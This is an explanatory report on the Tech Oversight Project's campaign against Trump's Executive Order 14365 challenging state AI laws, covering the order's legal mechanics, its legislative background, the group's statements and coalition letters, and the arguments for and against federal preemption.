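# The Tech Oversight Project's opposition to Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

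## What did the order tell federal agencies to do, and who is the Tech Oversight Project?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in court and to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. The Tech Oversight Project is a Washington advocacy group that campaigns against the largest technology companies. It dismissed a leaked draft of the order as "Another Big Tech Handout" and condemned the final version the day after Trump signed it. Both statements appear on its *A.I.* page.

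### Preemption, and the limits of an executive order

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A valid federal statute preempts state laws that conflict with it, so Congress could override some or all state AI rules by passing one. A federal agency can sometimes do the same by regulation, but generally only where Congress has given it authority over the subject. A president cannot preempt state law on his own. An executive order is an instruction to the officials who work under him, so state statutes stay in force regardless of its contents.

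Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI, pointed out that the order does not preempt any state AI law or claim to. Some headlines suggested that it did. The law firm Gibson Dunn concluded in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* that businesses should therefore plan to keep complying with the state laws that apply to them. A president can, however, have his lawyers sue, have his agencies attach conditions to grants, and ask Congress for a statute, and Trump's order does all three.

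### Two attempts in Congress, then the order

Republicans in Congress had tried legislation first. Their 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, which they tied to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which gives states money to extend internet access. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill held $42 billion of broadband money hostage. According to Bullock, the final drafts were narrower, since a state would have risked its BEAD money only by accepting a share of $500 million in new funds.

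Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz worked out a softer version of the moratorium. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, described it as a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision, which the Senate passed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Opposition came from both parties. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from Cantwell's side, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the moratorium. Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI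 Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The executive order gives both advisers duties.

The second attempt came in November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News on the 17th that Republican leaders were looking at the defence policy bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) reproduced that interview two days later under a headline about "zombie" preemption. FedScoop reported that Trump also backed the idea in a social media post, calling for a federal standard in the defence bill or another bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that the provision's text was never clear.

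During those talks, a draft executive order leaked. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described it on 19 November, and a White House official responded that discussion of any unannounced order was "speculation". Axios also reported that Republicans were split. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had both opposed preemption as a bailout for Big Tech, the same criticism the Tech Oversight Project was making.

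On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Six days later Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week, complaining that companies could not be expected to seek fifty approvals (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules*, 2025). He signed it that Thursday. The Federal Register published the official text on 16 December as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

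### How the order works

Six of the order's nine sections (sections 3 to 8) assign tasks to officials. The dates below are calculated from the time periods in the Federal Register (2025) text, most of which start on the day of signing.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish the list of onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
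| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue the BEAD funding conditions | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman, Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes the list |
| 7 | Chairman, Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on deceptive AI outputs | 11 March 2026 |
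| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Draft a law for Congress | None |

Nearly every step in the order requires an official to consult the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, who was Sacks when Trump signed it.

The task force is a Justice Department unit whose only job is to sue over state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order lists three grounds for suing. The first is that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read that grant as an implied limit on the states, known as the dormant commerce clause. Challenges under this doctrine are hard to win. Bullock reads the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* as generally sparing state laws that do not purposely discriminate against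 out-of-state businesses. The second ground is that existing federal regulations preempt the law. The third is that the law is "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment. A state law is invalidated only if a judge agrees.

The Commerce Department's list of onerous state AI laws is more important than the word "evaluation" suggests. The order does not define "onerous". Commerce must judge the laws against the single sentence in section 2, which commits the United States to global AI dominance through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce has wide discretion over what else to include. It may also name state laws that it thinks promote innovation.

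Colorado is the easiest example, because its law on "algorithmic discrimination" is the only state law that section 1 of the order singles out. That law requires companies that develop or use certain AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination. If Commerce put it on the list, several things could follow:

- Colorado would become ineligible for part of its BEAD money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
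- The task force could sue, whether or not Commerce had also marked the law for referral.
- Any federal agency that found it had the legal power could make its discretionary grants depend on a binding promise from Colorado not to enforce the law while the grant ran.

Publication of the list, whichever laws were on it, would also start the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days.

The task force can sue without waiting for Commerce, even over laws that Commerce never lists. A lawsuit can also affect a state's funding, because the grant review in section 5(b) covers laws the task force has challenged as well as laws on the list. But the BEAD condition applies only to states with listed laws, so it cannot apply to any state without a list.

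Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency divided the money among 56 states and territories two years later. In June 2025 the same agency restructured the programme and withdrew its approval for every use other than building networks. The order calls the money left over "non-deployment funds", and Bullock puts the estimate at more than $21 billion. Federal agencies also pay state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. Bullock expects most of these grants to be unaffected, since Congress never meant them to influence AI policy. He still considers the funding section the part of the order most likely to change what states do, because a legislature can drop a bill to protect its grants even if no court has ruled.

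The two commission steps are attempts to preempt state laws under statutes that Congress has already passed. The Federal Communications Commission must consider whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The commission would struggle to show that it has the authority to do this, because it regulates telecommunications and AI is not a telecommunications service. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, who firmly supports preemption but thought the commission "highly unlikely" to succeed.

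The order requires the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require AI models to give false answers. The argument is that such a state law would force a company to deceive consumers, so the federal ban would prevail. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, although companies could cite it in court. Bullock could find no earlier case in which the commission had used the ban to displace a state's civil rights or consumer protection law.

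Section 8 directs Sacks and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to write a recommended statute for Congress that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. They may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The administration may add other topics to this list. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, and the order sets no similar limits on the task force or the funding conditions.

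### What changed after the leak

Bullock judged the signed order "virtually identical" in substance to the draft, and most of the edits are small. The newsletter Transformer published the draft in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, and a forum post, *Rumored Trump EO*, contains a machine transcription that can be compared with the signed order clause by clause.

The order's title changed from "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" to "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Bullock thinks nobody should take the new title at face value, because the order is mostly about stopping states from legislating, which polls much worse than a federal framework.

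The most telling cut from the draft was its attack on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety protocols. The draft called SB 53 burdensome and said it was based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stoke fear to shape regulation to their own advantage. The signed order still criticizes Colorado. Bullock lowered his estimate that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable", which seems about right, since the order's operative sections could still be used against the law.

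The draft told Commerce to look for state laws that conflicted with the policy in section 1, which also contained the complaints about California and Colorado. The signed order refers instead to the one-sentence policy in section 2 and adds the word "onerous". It also narrows the task force's remit on paper, from challenging "State AI laws" to challenging those inconsistent with that policy.

Section 8(b), including its child safety exception, is new; the draft did not mention children. The final order also drops the draft's requirement that agencies take "immediate steps" in the grant review and adds a requirement that they consult Sacks.

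### The Tech Oversight Project

The Tech Oversight Project launched on 18 January 2022 with a campaign for the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill to bar the big platforms from certain anti-competitive conduct. Common Dreams' *New Project Launched as 'Direct Counterweight' to Big Tech* (2022) quoted its executive director, Sacha Haworth, on the plan to offset industry-funded organisations such as NetChoice and the Connected Commerce Council by running the effort like an election campaign. The group's *About Us* now lists its remit as antitrust, online safety, privacy and AI, and its methods as research, rapid response and "aggressive media tactics", in Washington and in state capitals.

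The group calls itself a nonprofit on that page but does not give its tax category. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, reported in 2022 that donations through the group's website were not tax-deductible and went through ActBlue, a payment service that Democratic campaigns use. That would fit a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation, a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely and does not have to name its donors publicly, but it does not prove that the group is one.

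The Tech Oversight Project's main funders at launch were the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit led by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, according to a Washington Post extract in beSpacific's *Big Tech foes launch 'campaign-style' initiative to push for antitrust legislation*. The Tech Oversight Project has republished a similar account from The Hill on its website. The Omidyar Network's grant list shows $150,000 for the group, approved on 1 December 2023. Three days earlier, the network had approved $400,000 for Economic Security Project Action, the other launch funder, though nothing in the list indicates that any of that money went on to the Tech Oversight Project.

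The list stops in March 2024. The group says it is supported by "everyday people who want to hold Big Tech accountable" but gives no names, amounts or shares. The funders of its campaign against the order are therefore undisclosed.

Haworth previously worked on Democratic campaigns. Her biography on the Tech Oversight Project's site lists work for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, House Majority PAC (which works to elect Democrats to the House), and on Capitol Hill. In the 2020 presidential election, she ran paid media for American Bridge 21st Century, aiming advertisements at former Trump voters in rural areas. She has a master's degree in public policy from Georgetown University. According to InfluenceWatch, she was also communications director for Kyrsten Sinema's 2018 Senate campaign. Her deputy, Kyle Morse, has also advised Democratic campaigns. Readers may fairly discount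 the group's views of Trump's motives because of these ties, but the ties have no bearing on whether the group describes the order's provisions correctly.

The Tech Oversight Project is easily confused with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a separate privacy and civil rights group in New York that brings lawsuits and provides legal services, mainly to challenge state and local surveillance. Like the Tech Oversight Project, S.T.O.P. has received Omidyar money ($100,000 in 2021) and supported New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and both groups condemned the order on the same day. S.T.O.P. (2025) described the order as "banning state legislatures from passing laws regulating artificial intelligence", but an executive order cannot do that.

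## What did the group and its director say, and which coalition letters did it sign?

Haworth issued three statements on federal preemption within 23 days. The first, on 19 November 2025, was about the defence bill, the second about the leaked draft of the order, and the third about the order Trump signed. Her emphasis shifted from harm to children towards the political damage to Trump.

Much of the wording predated the order. On 12 May the Tech Oversight Project had condemned "Big Tech Handouts" in the House budget package, which contained the ten-year moratorium. In a statement on 30 June, the day before the Senate struck the moratorium, Haworth called for more oversight, "not AI amnesty", and accused Republicans of "yet another giveaway to Big Tech" (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). "Amnesty" meant letting companies escape state laws. Opponents on the right also used the word, including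 Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

### Three statements, from the defence bill to the signed order

On 19 November Haworth said that preemption in the defence bill would give "law-breaking companies a blanket get-out-of-jail-free card". She argued that AI products were already killing people, discriminating against vulnerable communities and raising energy bills. She added that nothing had changed since the 99–1 vote "except that more people have been scammed and more kids are dead". The Tech Oversight Project quoted her calling the measure "AI amnesty" and a "Big Tech handout".

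The next day's statement, which called the leaked draft a "Big Tech Handout" in its headline, is the harshest of the three. Haworth said that Alabama, California, New York and other states had passed laws to protect children from chatbots and AI-generated sexual abuse material, and that these protections had "no federal equivalent". She said that the draft would strip them away and that it threatened to set up a "taxpayer-funded death panel" that would decide "whether kids live or die".

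"Death panel" is a loaded phrase that opponents of Barack Obama's health care bill used in 2009 for a body that did not exist. In its introduction to Haworth's quotation, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) more plainly described a "review panel of unelected bureaucrats" choosing behind closed doors which state laws to challenge. It did not name the panel, but the description best fits the AI Litigation Task Force.

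In the rest of the 20 November statement, Haworth said the proposal proved that Trump was "just taking orders from Big Tech CEOs". She also warned of mass job losses, data centres that push up household energy bills, and "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to decide what each customer pays.

By 12 December, the day after Trump signed, the children had gone. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) introduced Haworth's statement with the threat to withhold broadband funding, and Haworth made three claims about what she called the "Trump-Sacks executive order":

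- The White House listens only to "powerful Big Tech CEOs who fund ballrooms". This refers to the ballroom that Trump is building at the White House with help from technology companies, which the Tech Oversight Project had attacked in a release on 24 October.
- The order "will almost certainly backfire". Democratic states would keep passing AI laws regardless, while Republican states, many of which have strong AI laws of their own, would "fall behind".
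- The order puts the administration at odds with "over two-thirds of Americans" and with Trump's "AI-skeptic MAGA base", meaning the core supporters of his Make America Great Again movement.

The second claim is a prediction. Haworth seems to base it on the idea that a funding threat works best on states that want to stay on good terms with the White House. Republican states would then give up protections for their residents while Democratic states kept theirs, which is presumably not what Trump intended.

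The emphasis may have changed because the order itself had changed. The final version included the new child safety exception, and Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not push back on children's safety laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. That made the phrase "death panel" harder to repeat. Republican criticism of the order had also given Haworth a new political argument. The group never explained the change, and its newsletter returned to the subject of children the following week, describing the order as punishing states for protecting people from AI products that were "even killing kids".

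That newsletter, the Tech Oversight Project's *Ending Public Funding for Big Tech AI* (2025), also called the order "more-than-likely illegal", a charge missing from all three statements. The group looked forward to states challenging the order but gave no legal argument for the charge. It relied mostly on Republican and conservative critics, quoting Governor DeSantis's point that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation and Bannon's remark that Sacks had made the concept of AI amnesty "toxic".

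### How allied groups described the order

The Tech Oversight Project called the draft order a "handout". Its 12 December statement uses neither that word nor "giveaway", which is how Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that had campaigned against the moratorium, described the order. Demand Progress used the word in the headline of *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025), published on 8 December after Trump announced that he would sign. The difference is small, since the Tech Oversight Project had also written of "giveaways" in a September release about a different AI bill, by Senator Cruz.

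Demand Progress also mentioned the ballroom before Haworth did. Its policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, said that punishing states made sense only if Trump wanted to please the technology elites who had helped pay for "his campaign, his inauguration and his ballroom". UltraViolet Action (2025), a women's rights group, said that only Trump's wealthy donors in the technology sector would benefit from the order. So Haworth's accusation about motive was common among the order's critics.

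Other allies said more about how the order worked. In *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust group, stressed that an executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws" and described this one as an attempt to intimidate states through lawsuits and funding threats. That statement is a better guide to the order's legal effect than anything Haworth said. The Center for Humane Technology objected in *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* that the order discouraged state rules without supplying a national framework to replace them, which would leave a "vacuum for accountability".

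Haworth's statement on the signed order stands out for its electoral argument. Garofalo also mentioned voters' worries across the political spectrum, but Haworth predicted that the order would hurt Republican states in particular and divide Trump from his supporters. One would expect this argument from Haworth, a former campaign strategist, and it is aimed at politicians more than at courts.

### The coalition letters

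The Tech Oversight Project signed at least four joint letters on AI policy between November 2025 and September 2026. The table also includes two letters that readers could easily mistake for the group's own.

| Date | Subject | Signatories | Did the group sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Against the moratorium in the budget bill | About 140 | No |
| 19 November 2025 | Against preemption in the defence bill | More than 250 | Yes |
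| 15 April 2026 | Asking five House Democrats to disavow an AI industry political committee | 14 | Yes, as organiser |
| 21 May 2026 | Asking Representative Lori Trahan to reject a preemption deal | 47 | Yes, as organiser |
| 18 June 2026 | Against the Obernolte–Trahan preemption bill | More than 130 | Unclear |
| September 2026 | Public release of the White House's AI framework | 28 | Yes |

The November letter, organised by Demand Progress, was the largest. Demand Progress' release *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) names the Tech Oversight Project as a signatory. The letter went to the leaders of both parties in Congress and to the senior members of the two armed services committees. It is dated the day news of the draft order broke, but it concerns only the defence bill and does not mention an executive order.

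The signatories mainly argued that, under preemption, a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". They added that states might no longer be able to demand enough information about an AI system to enforce even general laws, such as those against discrimination. Their examples of harm included chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors, biased health care decisions and sexual deepfakes of women and girls. They asked for "meaningful federal protections" and for states to keep the power to legislate.

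The signatories to Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) include the Service Employees International Union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mozilla, Greenpeace USA and the school superintendents' association. The Tech Oversight Project, S.T.O.P. and Tech Oversight California have separate entries. Economic Security Project Action, one of the Tech Oversight Project's launch funders, also signed.

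Much of the text, including the passage about deliberately harmful algorithms, came from the May 2025 letter against the moratorium, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). S.T.O.P. signed that letter, but the Tech Oversight Project did not and instead opposed the moratorium in its own statements.

No joint letter from advocacy groups aimed at the order itself has come to light. The closest documents each differ in some way:

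- The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) released a letter of 26 November from members of Congress, not advocacy groups, against preemption in the defence bill and the proposed executive order.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote to Congress on its own. EFF said its concerns would remain whether preemption came in the defence bill, a separate bill or an executive order.
- The Lawyers' Committee (2025) published a joint statement by civil rights organisations on 12 December. It responded to the new order but gave the number of an older one, Executive Order 14179.

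The Tech Oversight Project's opposition to the order therefore rests on its own statements and newsletter. Its coalition work was aimed mainly at Congress.

### The campaign against Leading the Future

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law on 20 December, nine days after Trump signed the order. The act sets safety requirements for the developers of the most advanced AI models, and the Tech Oversight Project had supported it throughout the 2025 session. That day, the group congratulated the bill's two sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, on "successfully standing up to Big Tech". On 12 January it released a Morning Consult poll about Trump's closeness to technology companies, which was also the theme of Haworth's ballroom remark.

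Bores was by then running for Congress, and had been targeted by Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money). Its backers include venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Because Leading the Future supports preemption, the Tech Oversight Project treated it as the electoral arm of the campaign for the order's policy.

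The April letter asked Representatives Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam, all Democrats, to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. The 13 other signatories were children's safety, disability rights, AI safety and technology watchdog groups. In the letter, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) described Leading the Future as "funded by Donald Trump's biggest backers". Its accompanying release, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), added that preemption would ban existing state laws that protect children and teenagers from dangerous AI products. Neither of the group's June newsletters on preemption mentions any of the five representatives agreeing to the request.

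The group's newsletter that month, *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*, argued that Democrats in particular should refuse the money. Leading the Future had presented itself as bipartisan, which angered White House aides who feared it would spend against Republicans. According to the newsletter, the industry needs Trump to get preemption, so the committee now attacks Democrats and defers to Republicans. Its main example was a Georgia special election in which Leading the Future spent more than $686,000 in the final days. The theory is plausible, but one race and some anonymous quotations are thin support for it.

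The Tech Oversight Project (2026) used campaign finance filings made public on the day of the letter to argue that a "small handful" of executives was paying for the campaign, and that Leading the Future's newly announced $15 million had come entirely from Andreessen and Horowitz. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future alone raised $25 million in the first quarter, and that the committee put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million to date.

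OpenAI's role became a separate dispute. The company's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the super PAC was "not OpenAI". In an undated release, the Tech Oversight Project replied that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million, about a third of the $75 million that Leading the Future had raised by then. Those donations show that OpenAI's president is a major funder, but they do not establish Haworth's allegation that the company directs the committee.

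The accusations grew more serious in May and June. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) publicised research by the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, which linked Leading the Future to a fake news site where AI bots posed as reporters. The title of a June newsletter, *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, makes a much stronger claim than its text, which describes anonymous accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC.

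The group has also overstated the committee's spending. In the May letter to Trahan, the signatories wrote that Leading the Future "is spending hundreds of millions of dollars in the midterms". Three weeks later, the Tech Oversight Project's own tracker, *Election 2026* (2026), showed about $237 million raised and $54 million spent by 17 committees combined.

Haworth said in April that AI super PAC money was "becoming toxic". The evidence since then is mixed. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June after the two largest AI super PAC networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of figures from The Intercept. But by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future's network reported having $34 million left. Sledge (2026), in *AI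 Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed the change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash.

### The Trahan letter and after

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had helped the coalition defeat the moratorium in 2025. By May 2026 she was negotiating a bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would preempt some state AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 46 other organisations wrote to her on 21 May, asking her to leave the talks and say publicly that she would not support a federal AI bill that preempts state law.

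They warned that a deal would "irrevocably mar" her record and offered to work with her on a federal baseline that left states free to pass stricter laws. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography.

Despite the letter, Trahan and Obernolte released their draft in early June, and the group responded on June 4 with polls from both their districts. In the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), Haworth said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and called it an "AI amnesty bill". A floor sets minimum protections that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further.

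She objected more specifically to the bill's ban on state laws about AI model development. Companies could argue that almost any rule, including one on chatbot safety, regulates how a model is developed. The Tech Oversight Project's *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record*, a newsletter from later that month, repeated the point and urged Congress to "raise the floor". This argument is more precise than any in the statements on the executive order, perhaps because the group had the text of a bill to respond to.

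Demand Progress organised the larger June letter against the same bill. The seven other signatories named in its release, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), do not include the Tech Oversight Project. The Project may still have signed, since it shared the letter's position.

The only later document found from the group is the September letter it co-signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Other signatories include Public Citizen, Demand Progress and two free-market organisations, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute.

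## Do the group's charges hold up against the administration's case?

Trump and Sacks defended the order by arguing that state AI laws burden start-ups, force ideological bias into AI models, regulate business in other states, and slow the United States in a race with China. Haworth rarely answered these arguments directly, and talked instead about whom the order served, what it would do to children and how voters would react. Most replies to the administration's arguments come from other critics, especially Bullock.

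### The case for overriding state laws

**Start-ups.** Trump wrote in section 1 of the order that state-by-state regulation creates "50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". A small company may lack the legal department that a large one already has to track those rules. At the signing, Sacks counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and over 100 already passed, according to Tech Policy Press. ClickOrlando (2025) reported that Trump also repeated his complaint about fifty separate approvals. The administration argued in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that cutting these costs would "lower barriers to entry".

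By Sacks's own count, most of the bills had not become law, so the numbers overstate the burden. "Approvals" is also the wrong word for a law like California's SB 53. Few start-ups build the most advanced models, and Bullock describes SB 53 as a light-touch law requiring the kind of safety protocols that every developer of such models already writes and publishes.

The argument works better against Colorado's law, which covers companies that use certain AI systems as well as those that build them. Bullock calls its record-keeping requirements "headache-inducing". Some of the administration's critics also dislike a patchwork of state laws. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that one federal standard would be better than 50 state ones, but that the White House's later proposal to Congress was too weak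 to replace what states were doing.

On bias, Trump's example in the order is again Colorado's law, SB 24-205, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. If a lender's model accurately predicted that one group would default more often than another, a developer who feared liability for unequal results might adjust the scores until the groups matched, making the predictions less accurate. Under the theory in section 7 of the order, selling the adjusted scores would deceive customers and so break federal law.

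Bullock finds two problems with this. First, Colorado defined algorithmic discrimination to include only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so its law could require an altered output only where some other valid law already did. Second, a false output is not necessarily deceptive. Under the commission's precedents, deception requires a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A company can avoid misleading its customers by telling them how its model works, and Colorado's law required extensive disclosure.

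Bullock thinks states would probably win in court on this point, though he considers Colorado's SB 24-205 "a pretty bad law". Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed it, disliked it enough to support broad federal preemption. The administration therefore has a reasonable policy complaint about the law but a weak legal theory for acting on it.

According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site, Sacks argued that AI is interstate commerce, and so a federal matter, because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second and run it in a third. That is a strong argument for Congress's power to pass a national law. The AI Litigation Task Force has a harder job because Congress has not passed one, so it must rely on the dormant commerce clause to persuade judges to strike down state laws.

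Two Supreme Court decisions matter most here:

- *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) concerned an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there too. The court struck it down. It held that a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is valid unless the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.
- *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned California's restrictions on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which live in other states. The court rejected the challenge, which is why Bullock thinks non-discriminatory state laws are generally safe.

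Supporters of preemption prefer *Pike* because few state AI laws favour local companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the *Pike* argument in September 2025, claiming that bills such as New York's RAISE Act were unlikely to improve safety enough to justify their costs. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, which *Ross* leaves to voters and legislatures. The *Pike* court also noted that the law before it did not concern safety, an area where courts have long accepted local regulation. A state that exempted its own AI companies from a burdensome rule would probably lose in court. Bullock expects Colorado's law and the best-known laws on advanced models to survive.

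**China.** Trump said in the fact sheet that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* quoted him at the signing as saying that China is unified because President Xi has the only vote. The White House added that the most restrictive states should not "dictate national AI policy". The best version of the argument is that if companies build one product for the whole country, California's legislature can in effect set rules for everyone, including on a technology with military uses.

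The administration's argument depends on state laws slowing American companies, but neither the order nor the fact sheet estimates any delay or cost. In the fact sheet, Trump also credited AI investment with making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, at a time when states had already passed more than 100 AI laws. The administration could answer that it was worried about future laws. But the think tank CSIS objected in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that the order targeted state laws well before any durable federal framework was in place.

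### Does the order serve Big Tech?

The technology industry wanted the order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) called it a policy win for the industry after months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Bullock presumes that the order's reference to interstate commerce, one of the government's grounds for suing states, comes from an argument made by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

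The evidence about money is less precise. In January 2026 the group said Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta had spent "hundreds of millions" on Trump's "campaign apparatus" and the White House ballroom. Its *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), which contains the claim, does not break the sum down by company or purpose. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said Big Tech had also donated to Trump's inaugural committee. Common Dreams (2025) quoted his estimate that the industry had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle. That figure indicates the industry's political influence, but Weissman did not say how much of the money went to Trump.

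Sacks's role is a more specific concern. ClickOrlando described him as a venture capitalist "with extensive AI investments". The order required officials to consult him at nearly every step, though he did not have the final decision on lawsuits. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo in which the Attorney General set up the task force, put the Attorney General or a designee in charge and drew the named members from within the department. Sacks's office was one of four that the task force had to consult "from time to time". The objection is still fair, whatever his motives were, because an investor in AI was helping to choose which AI rules the government would challenge.

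Haworth went further, saying the order "proves" the White House listens only to Big Tech executives. Donations, lobbying and a favourable result show that the companies had access and got something they wanted, but not why Trump signed. He made deregulating AI his policy in January 2025, in his first week in office, which is consistent with either conviction or a wish to reward donors.

"Big Tech" is also too narrow a description of who might gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, and small companies would benefit from simpler rules if the administration is right about compliance costs. The largest developers would benefit most from removing laws such as SB 53, because those are the companies it regulates. The technology sector was not unanimous either. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the November letter against preemption in the defence bill.

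### Does the order threaten child safety laws?

The leaked draft had no exception for child safety, so Haworth had reason to worry when she attacked it on 20 November. But she misdescribed the order when she said a "death panel" would decide "what state laws will actually apply", because that power belongs to the courts. The funding conditions are a more realistic danger, because they could work without a court ruling.

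The signed order leaves some of that danger in place, because its child safety exception covers only the proposed bill for Congress. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation warned its supporters about this gap in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*. The administration's answer was Sacks's verbal promise at the signing to leave child safety laws alone. Bullock doubts that the administration could apply such a promise consistently, because "child safety" is vague and legislators could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes to fit it.

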